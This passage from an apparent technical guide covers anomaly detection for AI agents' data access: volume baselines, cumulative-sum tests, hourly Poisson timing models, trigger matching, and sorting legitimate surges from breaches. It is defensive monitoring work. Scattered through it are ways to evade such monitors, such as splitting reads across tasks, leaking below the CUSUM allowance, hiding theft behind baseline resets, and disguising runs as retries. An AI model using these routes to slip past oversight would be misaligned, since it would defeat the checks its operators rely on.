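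A thief can evade a baseline of reads per task by spreading the reads over many small tasks, so the daily total is still necessary. The baseline also depends on a log that ties each read to a task. The software should count reads with no task separately, because they can't be included in a per-task figure.

Another way to reduce variation is to keep a baseline for each table and hour. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company network with 200 people, 23 software services, and no AI agent accounts. Detection systems that kept false positives manageable missed thefts in which a service read whole tables or copied unusual amounts of data between sites.

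Canale then added z-scores for the number of rows each account read from each table at each hour of the day, and for the number of bytes in each transfer between sites. The new baselines detected 29 of 39 such thefts and produced no extra false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on the nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 thefts between sites. Canale added the new baselines after seeing which thefts had gone undetected, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect types of theft that nobody has anticipated. Individual baselines can also produce many false positives without further filtering. In the same simulation, a broader set covering 16 kinds of behaviour produced 317 a day when used alone.

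Finer splits leave less data in each baseline. If an agent reads 41 files a day across ten folders, splitting by folder and hour produces 240 baselines, most of which contain only zeros. A split by table and hour therefore suits a busy service account better than an agent that runs a few times a day.

Other agents can supply data that one agent lacks, as long as they do similar work. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) compared several AI applications in live use. Research agents made far more model calls per user message than chat assistants did, and the application issued over 89% of those calls without a new request from the user. A baseline that pooled the two would flag ordinary research and miss a chat assistant that started to behave like a research agent. Even two groups of coding agents can differ, with a median of ten tool calls per session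 in this study and 25 in *TraceLab*.

The measure should also suit the type of agent. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking retrievals across different customers' records for a support agent, and the number of queries for a data-analysis agent. It warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections. *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection*, from the security vendor Pillar Security, describes a hypothetical coding agent that normally makes five tool calls per session but makes 200 after an attacker takes control. No alert follows because the company monitors the agent against a baseline for ordinary applications.

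Comparing an agent with similar agents fails if the same attack reaches all of them. If 20 agents read the same poisoned document and each triples its file reads, none of them stands out from the group. Comparing each agent with its own history would still show the rise.

### Detecting slow leaks

The methods above judge each period separately, so a thief can take a little every day and never cross the threshold. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up small excesses across periods until the total is large enough to flag. Factories have long used it to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) standardises it for measurements and counts.

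Each day, the software takes the z-score, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the software sets it back to zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + z − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from accumulating. An alert follows when the running total exceeds a limit.

If a thief uses the agent with a mean of 41 files a day and a standard deviation of 2.2 to take three extra files every day, the agent reads 44 files a day, which is 1.36 deviations above the mean. A daily threshold of 3 deviations would require 48 files, so it never triggers. With an allowance of 0.5, the running total grows by 0.86 a day, to 0.86, 1.73, 2.59, 3.45, 4.32 and 5.18. It crosses a limit of 5 on the sixth day, after the thief has taken 18 files. In practice, the daily count would vary around 44, so the alert could come somewhat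 earlier or later.

In the Salesforce example, the same test would flag someone on the third day of taking 109 extra rows a day, which is just below the daily threshold. By then the thief would have about 330 extra rows, compared with the 4,052 that Martin took in one day.

A smaller allowance or limit catches leaks sooner but causes more false positives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common allowance and four standard deviations as a common limit. Those settings would catch the three-file leak on the fifth day. The statistics software company SigmaXL says some statisticians prefer an allowance of 0.9 to avoid alarms about changes too small to matter. With that allowance and a limit of 5, the alert would come on the eleventh day.

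The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average gap of 465 periods between false alarms for an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. That figure is for a test that covers both rises and falls. A test for rises alone would have about half as many false alarms, so a company running it daily on 500 agents would get roughly one every two days. In return, the test detects small changes much faster than a chart with a simple threshold. JMP's *Interpret a Two Sided CUSUM Chart* cites a 1976 result that it is about four times as fast for a shift of one deviation.

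These figures assume that daily totals follow the normal distribution and do not depend on one another. Bursty agents break both assumptions, and a single busy day can make the test useless for months. The month-end day of 400 files is about 163 deviations above the mean. Unless someone reset the running total afterwards, it would fall by only 0.5 each ordinary day and stay above the limit for most of a year. Capping each day's z-score at a value such as 3 prevents this, and the daily threshold still catches the spike.

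A thief can also stay within the allowance by taking one extra file a day. That is 0.45 deviations, slightly below the allowance of 0.5, so the running total has no steady upward trend and would cross the limit only if several unusually busy days fell close together. Lowering the allowance would catch this thief sooner but would also produce more false alarms. A baseline for access volume therefore limits how fast a thief can take files without being detected, but it doesn't rule out slow theft.

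### Keeping the baseline current

A new agent has no history, so most tools begin with a learning period in which they record activity but raise no alerts. NabaOS uses 24 hours, on the grounds that most agents follow a daily pattern. According to its documentation, false positives are likely for several days afterwards, and the detector misses attacks during the learning period. The agent-security tool grith counts calls instead of time, and a session needs 200 before the baseline affects the tool's decisions, according to its documentation page *Behavioural anomaly*. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks.

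The longer period is much safer for daily totals. One day gives a single total, which can't show how totals vary. Five days give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The range narrows to 0.7 to 1.6 times after 14 days, and 0.8 to 1.4 times after 28 days. But four weeks will usually include only one month-end, which is too few to show what a normal month-end looks like.

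Some products can't use a longer history even when one exists. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* explains that CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, trains its anomaly detection on up to two weeks of data. It models hourly, daily and weekly patterns. An AWS blog post adds that it cannot model one-time events such as Black Friday sales. It also would not learn a monthly surge from two weeks of data, so an agent that prepares accounts could look anomalous at every month-end.

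Until an agent has enough history, the software can estimate its normal volume using data from similar agents. For example, it can use a weighted average that shifts towards the agent's own record as that record grows. Suppose a new agent averages 60 files a day over four days, similar agents average 40, and the team gives the group average the same weight as ten days of data. The starting estimate is (4 × 60 + 10 × 40) ÷ 14, or about 46 files a day. After 40 days at the same rate, it would be 56. A team can also set a fixed ceiling during the warm-up period, such as 200 files a day, which requires no history.

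Giving each container (the isolated package in which cloud software runs) its own profile causes the same problem as issuing a new identity for every run. ARMO, which sells container security tools, notes that a container may last only minutes to a few hours, so the profile should carry over from one container to the next.

A working baseline needs regular updates. AWS recommends a rolling window that moves forward weekly for agents under active development, and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous, because the agent's normal work changes.

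A rolling window can hide a long theft. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines may lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists, because that behaviour becomes part of the normal record. Using the median does not help once the theft fills more than half the window. In a 14-day window, eight days at the thief's level make that level the new median. A team can guard against this by comparing each day with both the latest window and an older one, such as one that ended a month ago. The cumulative-sum test in particular needs a fixed reference mean, because a rolling mean would rise with the theft.

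Leaving flagged days out of the history also helps. In the 14-day example, excluding the month-end day reduced the standard deviation from 96 to 2.3. AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* calls it critical to exclude outages, deployments and holidays from the training data.

Permanently excluding flagged days keeps the baseline from adjusting to a lasting change in workload. If a company doubles an agent's work, for example, every day afterwards looks anomalous and the software discards it. Excluding every high day also makes the agent's activity look steadier than it is, which tightens the threshold and produces more alerts. A better rule is to exclude each flagged day until someone has investigated it, then return it to the history if the cause was legitimate and likely to recur.

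A change of model, prompt or tools can suddenly make an agent's file-access history irrelevant. A new model may open 12 files to answer a question for which the old model opened eight, and a new search tool may return 50 documents per search instead of five. AWS advises teams to display anomalies alongside deployments and model changes so that they can trace a shift to its cause. Salesforce suggests resetting an account's baseline when its user changes role, and the same reasoning applies when an agent's job changes. Aegis provides a command that clears one agent's profile without affecting the others.

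Every reset starts another warm-up period, in which a breach is harder to detect. A team that edits an agent's prompt every week and resets the baseline each time will never have more than seven days of history. It can avoid some of these resets by running the new version on a set of recorded requests before release. The team can keep the old baseline if the number of reads per request barely changes, and otherwise use the test runs as the first entries in the new history.

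An attacker who can edit an agent's prompt could also use the reset to hide theft, since the software would treat the theft as normal activity. Teams can reduce this risk by allowing a reset only after an approved change and keeping the fixed ceiling in force until the new baseline is ready.

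## Detecting queries outside an agent's schedule

The main objection to using query timing to detect breaches is that agents, unlike most employees, may legitimately work at 3 am. An Exabeam executive raised this objection in TechRadar and proposed comparing each agent's activity with its own normal behaviour. Exabeam sells software that does this, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Agents can legitimately run at any hour, so a fixed rule, such as an alert on every query after 8 pm, doesn't work. A separate baseline for each agent still works, because most agents run only when something triggers them, and those triggers usually follow a pattern.

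### Four types of schedule

Timer-driven agents have exact schedules. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* for Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, gives the example of a timer that messages an agent every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. An agent that runs once a night is easier to monitor, because its queries are expected at only one time.

User-driven agents follow their users' hours, which may include the night. *LEGION* (2026), a test of how well language models investigate security incidents, gives each job in an invented organisation its own sign-in pattern. Clinical staff work three shifts, while compliance analysts keep office hours. An agent that serves both groups would be busy at 3 am, but a request at that hour from a compliance analyst would still be unusual. To detect that request, software needs a baseline for the requesting user as well as for the agent.

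An event-driven agent runs when the events it responds to occur. A Microsoft tutorial lists new files, new database records, completed tasks, form responses and chat messages among the events that can start an agent. Employees create most new files during the working day, so an agent that processes those files will do little at night. An agent that handles web form responses may run at any hour if customers in other countries fill in the form.

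Only always-on agents, such as one that continuously scans incoming logs, lack a useful timing pattern. The Exabeam executive's objection applies fully to these agents. Salesforce describes similarly steady activity, day and night, from integration accounts, which connect one program to another.

| Type of agent | What starts a run | Normal timing | Clearest anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer-driven | A scheduler | Fixed times or intervals | A run between scheduled times |
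| User-driven | A person's request | The users' working hours | A request at an hour when that user never works |
| Event-driven | A new file, form or ticket | Follows the events | A run with no event before it |
| Always-on | Nothing after the initial start | Continuous | None based on the clock |

Many agents combine these types of trigger. NabaOS describes an agent that checks email at 7 am, watches share prices during market hours and writes a digest at 6 pm. A team should keep a separate timing baseline for each type, because regular activity can hide irregular activity. *Filtering automated polling traffic in NetFlow data*, by Heard, Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, describes a university computer that made 2.6 million connections over 97 days, spread fairly evenly around the clock. More than 80% were automatic requests repeated at fixed intervals, such as checks for new files. Removing these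 revealed a clear working day from 9 am to 6 pm.

Timed runs can also distort a person's baseline. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says that before authors publish an agent with event triggers, the software warns them about the agent using their credentials. The agent's night runs may then appear under the author's name. At first, they could cause false alerts because the employee seems to be working at 3 am. After a few weeks, night activity would be part of the account's baseline, so a thief using the account at night would not stand out.

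### Matching each run to its trigger

An off-schedule query is one made when the agent is not expected to run, or without a trigger that explains it. The more direct of the two main detection methods is to check each query for a trigger. This requires a list of each agent's approved triggers and a log of which trigger started each run.

When a run begins, the monitoring software looks for the trigger in the system that produced it: the scheduler's log for a timer, the ticket system for a ticket, or the chat log for a user's question. The agent's own report of why it ran is not enough, because an attacker who controls the agent can make it report anything. If the run and the trigger share an identifier, the match is exact. The software then marks the trigger as used, so a second run cannot match it unless the log shows a retry. The software flags every run without a trigger and every database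 query that belongs to no run.

Checking for queries that match no agent run helps detect the use of stolen keys, because a thief who connects directly to the database doesn't start a run in the agent's software. The check works at any hour, so the thief can't avoid it by querying only when the agent is scheduled to run.

If the two logs share no identifier, the software has to match them by time, which works poorly for busy agents. Suppose an agent receives 30 tickets an hour at random times, and the software accepts any query made within two minutes after a ticket arrives. Those windows cover about 63% of the hour, so a thief's query at a random moment would probably match a ticket. At night, with one ticket every two hours, the windows cover less than 2% of the time.

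Timers also differ in how much of the day their accepted windows cover. If an agent starts at 2 am each day and takes up to ten minutes, the window covers 0.7% of the day. If it starts every ten minutes and takes two minutes, the windows cover 20%.

Trigger matching doesn't detect an attacker who can supply a valid trigger. For example, anyone can start an agent that responds to a public web form. Prompt injections and dishonest users' requests usually pass too, because the run has a real trigger and the method doesn't check whether the agent should have read what it did.

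An attacker with access to an agent's settings could also add a new timer or change an existing one. Microsoft lets users edit a trigger's settings after they create it. The approved list should therefore be stored outside the agent's configuration, and the software should treat a new or changed trigger as an anomaly until someone approves it.

### Learning the expected count for each hour

The second method needs only the times of past queries, so a team can use it when trigger records are missing. The software estimates how many queries to expect in each of the week's 168 hours. *KISS methodologies for network management and anomaly detection* (2019) describes a simple version for network traffic, which groups data from previous weeks by weekday and time of day and uses the result as the forecast for the coming week.

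A single average for all hours would miss most off-schedule queries. Under NabaOS's limit of three times the hourly average, an agent that averages five tool calls an hour but has never worked at night could make 15 calls at 3 am without an alert. Its 6 pm digest would trigger an alert every evening if it needed 20 calls.

To score a new count, the software can use the Poisson model again, this time with a separate average for each hour. If λ is the expected number of queries in that hour, the probability of seeing k or more is:

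P(N ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

A lower probability means a more surprising count. Suppose an agent averages 12 queries between 2 and 3 pm on Tuesdays. The probability of 20 or more in that hour is 2.1%. If the same agent averages 0.02 queries between 3 and 4 am, the probability of at least one is 2.0%. Under the model, a query in the quiet hour is therefore about as surprising as 20 or more in the busy one.

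If the agent has never made a query in a given hour of the week, that hour's average is zero, so the formula gives any query then a probability of zero. But eight weeks of data contain only eight examples of each hour of the week. Even if the true rate were 0.37 queries an hour, all eight would be empty about 5% of the time. Combining similar hours gives a more reliable estimate. If the agent made no queries during eight night hours on each of 56 nights, that is 448 empty hours, and the same calculation lowers the highest plausible rate to about 0.007 queries an hour.

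*Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* also reduces the amount of history required, by assuming that every day has the same pattern but some days are busier than others. An hourly version would need 31 values (24 for the hours of the day and seven for the days of the week) instead of 168. That assumption would be wrong for an agent that prepares a report at 6 am only on Mondays.

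Canale used a simulation to test baselines for each table and hour of the day. The software compared an account's activity with its earlier activity at the same hour only if there were at least five earlier examples. Otherwise it used the account's activity at other hours, then on other tables, and finally the activity of other accounts that read the same table.

Dividing the week into shorter periods requires a longer history. *Network Lasso* (2015) used 15 weeks of data, with each week divided into 336 half-hours, to find unusual events in counts of people entering and leaving a building. A thief's two-minute run would stand out more in a half-hour than in an hour, but an agent that ran slightly late would also fall into the wrong period more often.

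### Treating time as a circle

Neighbouring hours can share data too, as long as the software treats the day as a circle. On an ordinary number line, 23:00 and 01:00 are 22 hours apart, although only two hours separate them. The correct distance between times a and b is:

distance = the smaller of |a − b| and 24 − |a − b|

An ordinary average of run times can be misleading when an agent runs on both sides of midnight. If it runs equally often at 23:00 and 01:00, the average is noon, so a run at midnight would appear to be 12 hours from normal. A circular average avoids this by treating each time as an angle on a 24-hour clock face. 23:00 is at 345 degrees and 01:00 is at 15 degrees, so their average is 0 degrees, or midnight. Weeks also wrap around, so the last hour of Sunday is next to the first hour of Monday.

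A circular average is still misleading for an agent with two separate busy periods. Runs at 7 am and 6 pm average to 12:30 pm, when the agent may do nothing. Keeping a count for every hour is safer, with circular distance used only to decide which hours are neighbours. Each query might add half its weight to its own hour and a quarter to the hour on each side. A timer set for 3 am that sometimes fires at 2:59 would then cause no alert.

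### Why the software should count runs

A small expected rate of queries can still produce many false positives across a large group of agents. Suppose a company has 200 agents, each with eight quiet hours a night, and expects 0.02 harmless queries per agent in each of those hours. That is 1,600 agent-hours a night, so an alert on every query would produce about 1,600 × 0.02 = 32 false positives a night.

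Requiring three queries from the same agent in one hour seems to solve the problem. Under the Poisson model, the probability of this is about 1.3 in a million for each agent-hour. Over 1,600 agent-hours a night, that gives about 0.002 false positives a night, or one every 16 months.

That figure is far too low because the model wrongly treats queries as independent. When a user asks one question at midnight, it starts a run in which the agent may make ten queries. If every stray run makes ten queries, a rate of 0.02 queries per agent-hour corresponds to 0.002 runs per agent-hour. The company would then have about 3.2 stray runs a night, and each would exceed the three-query threshold.

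| Alert rule for one agent in one hour | False positives a night if queries are independent | False positives a night if they come in runs of ten |
|---|---|---|
| At least one query | 32 | 3.2 |
| At least three queries | 0.002 | 3.2 |
| At least two runs | – | 0.003 |

Raising the threshold from one query to three makes no difference when queries arrive in batches of ten. The actual false-positive rate is about 1,500 times the rate the Poisson model predicted.

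People's computer use shows the same problem. *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* fitted models to two weeks of connections between one university computer and one internet server, then tested them on the next two weeks. It scored the gap between predicted and observed waiting times from 0 for a perfect fit to 1. A model with a constant rate scored 0.80. Adding daily and weekly cycles lowered the score to 0.67, and adding bursts as well lowered it to 0.10. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) reports that people's activity remains bursty after researchers remove the daily and weekly cycles.

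The software should therefore count runs and apply the Poisson formula to the counts. If the log has no session number, the software can group queries less than, say, five minutes apart into one run. In the example, an alert on any run in the quiet hours would produce about three false positives a night. If the software could match nine out of ten of those runs to trigger records and skip them, the company would get about one false positive every three nights. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many alerts are real breaches.

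Requiring two runs in the same hour would reduce false positives to about one every ten months, but would miss a thief who copied everything in a single run. A team would also still need a volume baseline, because counting runs doesn't distinguish a run of ten queries from a run of 10,000.

Even runs are not fully independent, because a fault can delay many agents at once. A more elaborate Poisson model, developed at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), allows for this by switching between a normal and an anomalous state, with settings for how often anomalies occur and how long they usually last. It can then treat several moderately busy hours in a row as one anomaly. *Anomaly Detection in Streaming Sensor Data* (2008) applied the model to counts of mobile phone calls, and UCI's *Statistical Models for Event Detection in Count Data* provides code and data from a campus building and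 a motorway.

### Ordinary causes of odd timing

Time zones can make normal work look suspicious and a theft look normal. In Salesforce's fictitious example of Emma Martin, the log shows small reads of her own contacts and accounts at 04:30 UTC and a theft through bulk reads at 14:31 UTC. If she worked in London, the small reads would fall in the middle of the night and the theft in the afternoon. If she worked in Singapore, the small reads would fall at lunchtime and the theft at 10:31 pm. Software should store every time in UTC but compute the baseline in the time zone that governs the agent's schedule or the user's working day.

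Clock changes can shift a run's local time by an hour. An agent scheduled for 02:00 UTC runs at 2 am in London in winter and 3 am in summer, so a baseline set in London time in winter would be an hour too early after the spring change. In New York, clocks skip from 2 am to 3 am in spring, so 2:30 am doesn't occur that day, and 1:30 am occurs twice when they go back in autumn. A job scheduled for one of those times may be missed or run twice, depending on the scheduler.

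Countries also change their clocks on different dates. In March 2026 the United States moved its clocks forward three weeks before Europe. During those weeks, requests from New York staff reached a London-based agent an hour earlier than usual by London time.

Retries can cause runs outside the schedule. If a database is unavailable at 2 am, an agent may try again at 2:05, 2:15 and 2:35. The log should link each retry to the original trigger so that the software doesn't treat it as an unexplained run. The software should also limit the number of retries and how long they can continue, or an attacker could pass off new runs as retries for the rest of the night.

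An outage can push an agent's queries well outside its usual hours. Suppose an agent normally handles 30 tickets an hour and its software fails from 6 pm to 10 pm. When it restarts, 120 tickets are waiting, and the agent may work through the night to clear them. Each run has a valid trigger, but the ticket may be hours old. If the detection software accepts only tickets from the last two minutes, it will flag all 120 runs. Matching each run to its ticket by number avoids this. The team can also group all the alerts that follow one outage, so investigators deal with them once.

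Late logs create a similar effect without any change in the agent's behaviour. A laptop that is offline all evening may send its records at midnight, so the software should use the time of each query, not the time its record arrived. In Canale's simulation, one detection system found 58% of attacks instead of 62% when some records arrived hours late and 2% never arrived. Canale attributes most of the drop to the missing records.

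A user-driven agent's query times also change when its user travels or works unusual shifts. In winter, 9 am in Singapore is 1 am in London, so a London employee on a business trip to Singapore would appear to work through the night. A travel calendar can explain the change, but a thief in Singapore with the employee's password would produce the same query times, so the team may still need to ask the employee.

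On-call schedules are easier to use because the employer already has them. In Canale's simulated company, one rule flagged night-time use of sensitive systems unless the person was on call. Without the on-call schedule, the company's fixed rules produced 76 false positives a day instead of 67, and the share of attacks detected barely changed. The rule applied to people, but it could also apply to requests they make through an agent.

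### What regular spacing can show

The gaps between queries can reveal a timer even when the log doesn't record one. Heard and colleagues divided a week into seconds and tested how strongly a computer's connections repeated at each possible interval. They then divided the strength of the strongest interval by the total for all intervals. A high ratio indicates that one fixed interval dominates. In their data, the computer contacted one Dropbox server about every 55.7 seconds.

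This test shows that a program is probably making the requests, but not whether they are legitimate. Malicious software often contacts its controller at fixed intervals, and ordinary programs check for updates on a regular schedule too. *Characterization of Periodic Network Traffic*, a thesis based on seven weeks of records from a university campus, found regular signals in games, cloud services, network scans and groups of hijacked computers. An attacker who adds a timer to an agent would also produce evenly spaced queries.

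A change in the spacing of queries is more informative than their regularity. If an agent has run every ten minutes for months, a second series of queries every seven minutes suggests another timer or another program using the agent's key. A sudden change from ten minutes to five could have the same cause, although a developer may have edited the schedule.

The software must also account for how the timer works. Some timers start runs at fixed clock times, so one late run doesn't affect the next. Others wait a set time, such as ten minutes, after the previous run ends. If each run takes 30 seconds, the start times then drift 30 seconds later every cycle, but the gap between the end of one run and the start of the next remains ten minutes.

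Bursts of connections can make a test detect a cycle that isn't there. Heard and colleagues found 176 connections to a digital library in three bursts, each lasting a second or two. The gaps between the bursts were 64 and 48 seconds, both multiples of 16, so the test initially detected a strong 16-second cycle. The researchers reduced such errors by recording only whether any connection occurred in each second, instead of how many.

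The time between queries in a run may help identify a stolen key. A language model usually needs a few seconds for each step, as the *TraceLab* timings showed, so hundreds of queries a tenth of a second apart suggest that no model is choosing each one. A thief using a simple copying program would produce this pattern. However, some legitimate tools send many queries in a single step, so a team should first record the normal gaps for each tool. A thief can also slow the program down or vary its delays, but it would then copy less data each hour.

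## Telling a legitimate surge from a breach

A legitimate surge is a rise in activity with an authorised cause, such as quarter-end reporting or a data migration. It can trigger the same alert as a breach. Breaches are so much rarer than harmless departures from the baseline that most alerts will be false positives, even if the detection software is very accurate.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs 500 agents for a year and tests each agent's activity once a day, for a total of 182,500 agent-days. Thieves take data on two of those agent-days. The software flags 90% of agent-days with a breach (the detection rate) and 1% of normal ones (the false-positive rate). Over the year, the company can expect about 1,825 false alerts and 1.8 true ones.

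Bayes' rule gives the precision, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be real breaches:

precision = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

In this formula, b is the share of agent-days with a breach (2 in 182,500), d is the detection rate, and f is the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,825 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
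| 0.1% | 182 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would barely improve precision, because it would add only 0.2 true alerts a year and leave the 1,825 false ones. If daily totals are normally distributed, a z-score threshold of 3 would produce about 246 false alerts a year, with a precision of 0.7%. Hourly tests with a 1% false-positive rate would produce 43,800 false alerts a year.

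Even at the 1% rate, an alert raises the chance that a given agent-day contains a breach from 1 in 91,250 to about 1 in 1,000. People tend to ignore the first number when they estimate the second, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security. His example was a small network that writes a million audit records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even software that detects every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of all alarms would be real. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

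Axelsson acknowledged that his example might not suit anomaly detection, because someone using a stolen identity may leave far more records than a brief attack does. A longer breach gives the software more chances to detect it. If a theft lasts ten days and each day has an independent 25% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 94%. A team can therefore use a stricter threshold for long thefts than for one-day thefts.

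### The 2010 critique and the answers to it

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in other uses. A poor product recommendation does little harm, whereas a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Normal network traffic varies widely, and researchers had little realistic data for testing. They also described a "semantic gap", in which the software reports abnormal activity but the operator has to work out what it means.

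Later work has eased the base-rate problem but not solved it. One approach is to rank alerts and judge a system by how many attacks it finds within a fixed number of false positives. Canale allowed ten false positives a day in his simulated company, and behaviour baselines alone found 7% of attacks within that limit. He also tested systems that add up many weak signals about the same account. In one of these, giving less weight to rules that fire often cut false positives from 290 a day to 30 without reducing detection. His complete system, which has a language model review some of the alerts, found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day.

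Those results come from a simulation with 35 to 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than any real company faces. With two attacks a year, 5.8 false positives a day would mean about 2,100 false alerts a year for one or two real ones. The complete system also found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had held back while tuning its rules. On real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, his systems found the activity of a team of test attackers only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day. A fixed limit is harder to meet as a company grows. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one system found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%.

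A person or a language model can also check each alert. In Canale's simulation, language models removed about 90% of false positives but also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stage had detected. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI investigator that kept 97.1% of true alerts and rejected 73.4% of false ones. The paper estimates that experienced human analysts keep 85% to 90% of true alerts and reject 70% to 80% of false ones. With 1,825 false alerts a year, the AI investigator would still pass on about 485 of them a year, along with fewer than two true alerts.

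Waiting for more evidence can also help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies", which set how long to wait before acting on a signal. For example, the company with 500 agents could investigate only when an agent triggers alerts on two consecutive days. If normal days were independent, a 1% false-positive rate would then produce about 18 false alarms a year instead of 1,825. The actual number would be much higher, because a migration or a quarter-end can last several days. Waiting also gives a thief an extra day, and the rule misses any theft completed within a single day.

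### False-positive rates measured on agents

Uber has published the closest thing to a false-positive figure from live use. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes the company's detection system for coding agents, which processes over 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts true, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false. The non-malicious alerts came mainly from Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alerts came from legitimate surges in reading, when an agent analysed a large codebase with many files.

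These figures are shares of alerts, not of sessions, so they don't give a false-positive rate. Uber's system also differs from a baseline because it uses language models to examine prompts, reasoning and tool calls. The most common true alerts concerned exposed passwords and keys, and because this problem is relatively frequent, it raises precision.

On a test set that Li and colleagues built, three rival detectors flagged between 30 and 40 of 260 harmless tasks, or 12% to 15%. Uber's detector flagged none and caught 28 of 42 attacks. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless tasks in the long run would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 260. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean more than 100 daily false alerts.

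*AgentGuardian* (2026) comes closer to a baseline for volume and timing. It learns limits on an agent's working hours, processing time, input length and file paths, and the usual order of its tool calls. After training on 60 normal runs for each of two applications, it wrongly rejected 8 of 80 normal runs and missed 2 of 20 violations. Half the false rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times, so large but legitimate jobs were a major cause of false alarms.

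*TraceAegis* (2025), which checks the order and conditions of an agent's tool calls, reports precision between 72% and 99%. Its results imply that about half of the test runs were abnormal. In one test, it had a precision of 96.7% and flagged about 3.3% of normal runs. If each of the 500 agents made one run a day, the same rate would produce about 6,000 false alerts a year, and precision would fall to 0.03%. Simple statistics can perform badly even on a test set full of attacks. In *From Noise to Signal*, a statistical detector missed 74.5% of the anomalies in a staged set of 75 sign-in scenarios.

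Nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate for an access-volume or query-timing baseline on agents in live use. A company can measure its own rate by running the baseline without sending alerts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 normal agent-days with no false positives, such as 500 agents running for 60 days.

### Common surges and the traces they leave

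Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. For AI agents, that means knowing what usually causes a surge and what evidence each cause leaves.

| Cause | Effect on the agent's reads | Trace outside the read counts |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-end or year-end reporting | Heavy reading of finance data around known dates | The accounting calendar and earlier quarters' logs |
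| Data migration | Nearly every file in a store, once each | An approved change ticket and matching writes to the new store |
| Re-indexing, which rebuilds a search index | Nearly every file, often in a fixed order | A job record and writes to the index |
| New group of users | More runs, with similar reads per run | New user IDs and a dated grant of access |
| Model or prompt update | Different reads per run, starting at a definite time | A deployment record |
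| Retry loop | The same files or queries again and again | Error messages and repeated call IDs |
| Audit or legal search | Broad searches of old and often sensitive files | A case number or a request from auditors or lawyers |

When an agent's file reads rise, checking both the number of runs and the files read per run can help identify the cause. Suppose an agent normally makes 100 runs a day and reads four files in each, and its daily total rises from 400 files to 1,000. If it made 250 runs of four files each, a new group of users could explain the rise. If it made 100 runs of ten files each, a prompt update could explain it. If it read four files in each of 99 runs and 604 in another, the team should look at the 604-file run first.

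Counting distinct files distinguishes a retry loop, which rereads the same files, from a migration, which reads each file once. It doesn't distinguish a migration from a theft, because a thief copying a folder also reads each file once.

Legal searches are especially hard to tell from theft. A lawyer may ask an agent to find every message that mentions a former employee and send the results to an outside law firm. The agent reads old files it has never opened and exports sensitive material in bulk. If the search is part of a confidential investigation, the security team may not be able to see the request. The legal department can name a contact to confirm that a search is genuine without explaining it.

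Some roles involve more bulk reading than others. *LEGION* includes harmless bulk file reads by compliance analysts because they can resemble theft. Business changes can also increase false positives. In Canale's simulation, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised one system's false positives from 30 a day to 35.

### Tests that separate a surge from a breach

Activity alone may not distinguish a legitimate surge from a breach. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. Rules based only on behaviour flagged both or neither. The study concludes that what matters is whether the company has authorised the tool. A surge and a theft can look just as alike, so investigators need evidence about authorisation and what happened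 to the data.

The most direct evidence that a surge is legitimate is a change record that explains it. The record should predate the surge and name the agent, the data store and the dates, and someone other than the requester should have approved it. For example, a ticket for moving the contracts archive does not explain reads of payroll files.

A breach inside a planned migration can pass this test. If the migration reads two million files over a weekend, a thief using the same agent could copy another 20,000 and raise the total by only 1%. The team can look for such a theft by comparing reads with writes. The agent should read each file once and write one copy to the new archive, so a read with no matching copy needs an explanation. This comparison fails if the attacker alters the migration software to send a second copy elsewhere, because the agent still reads each file only once.

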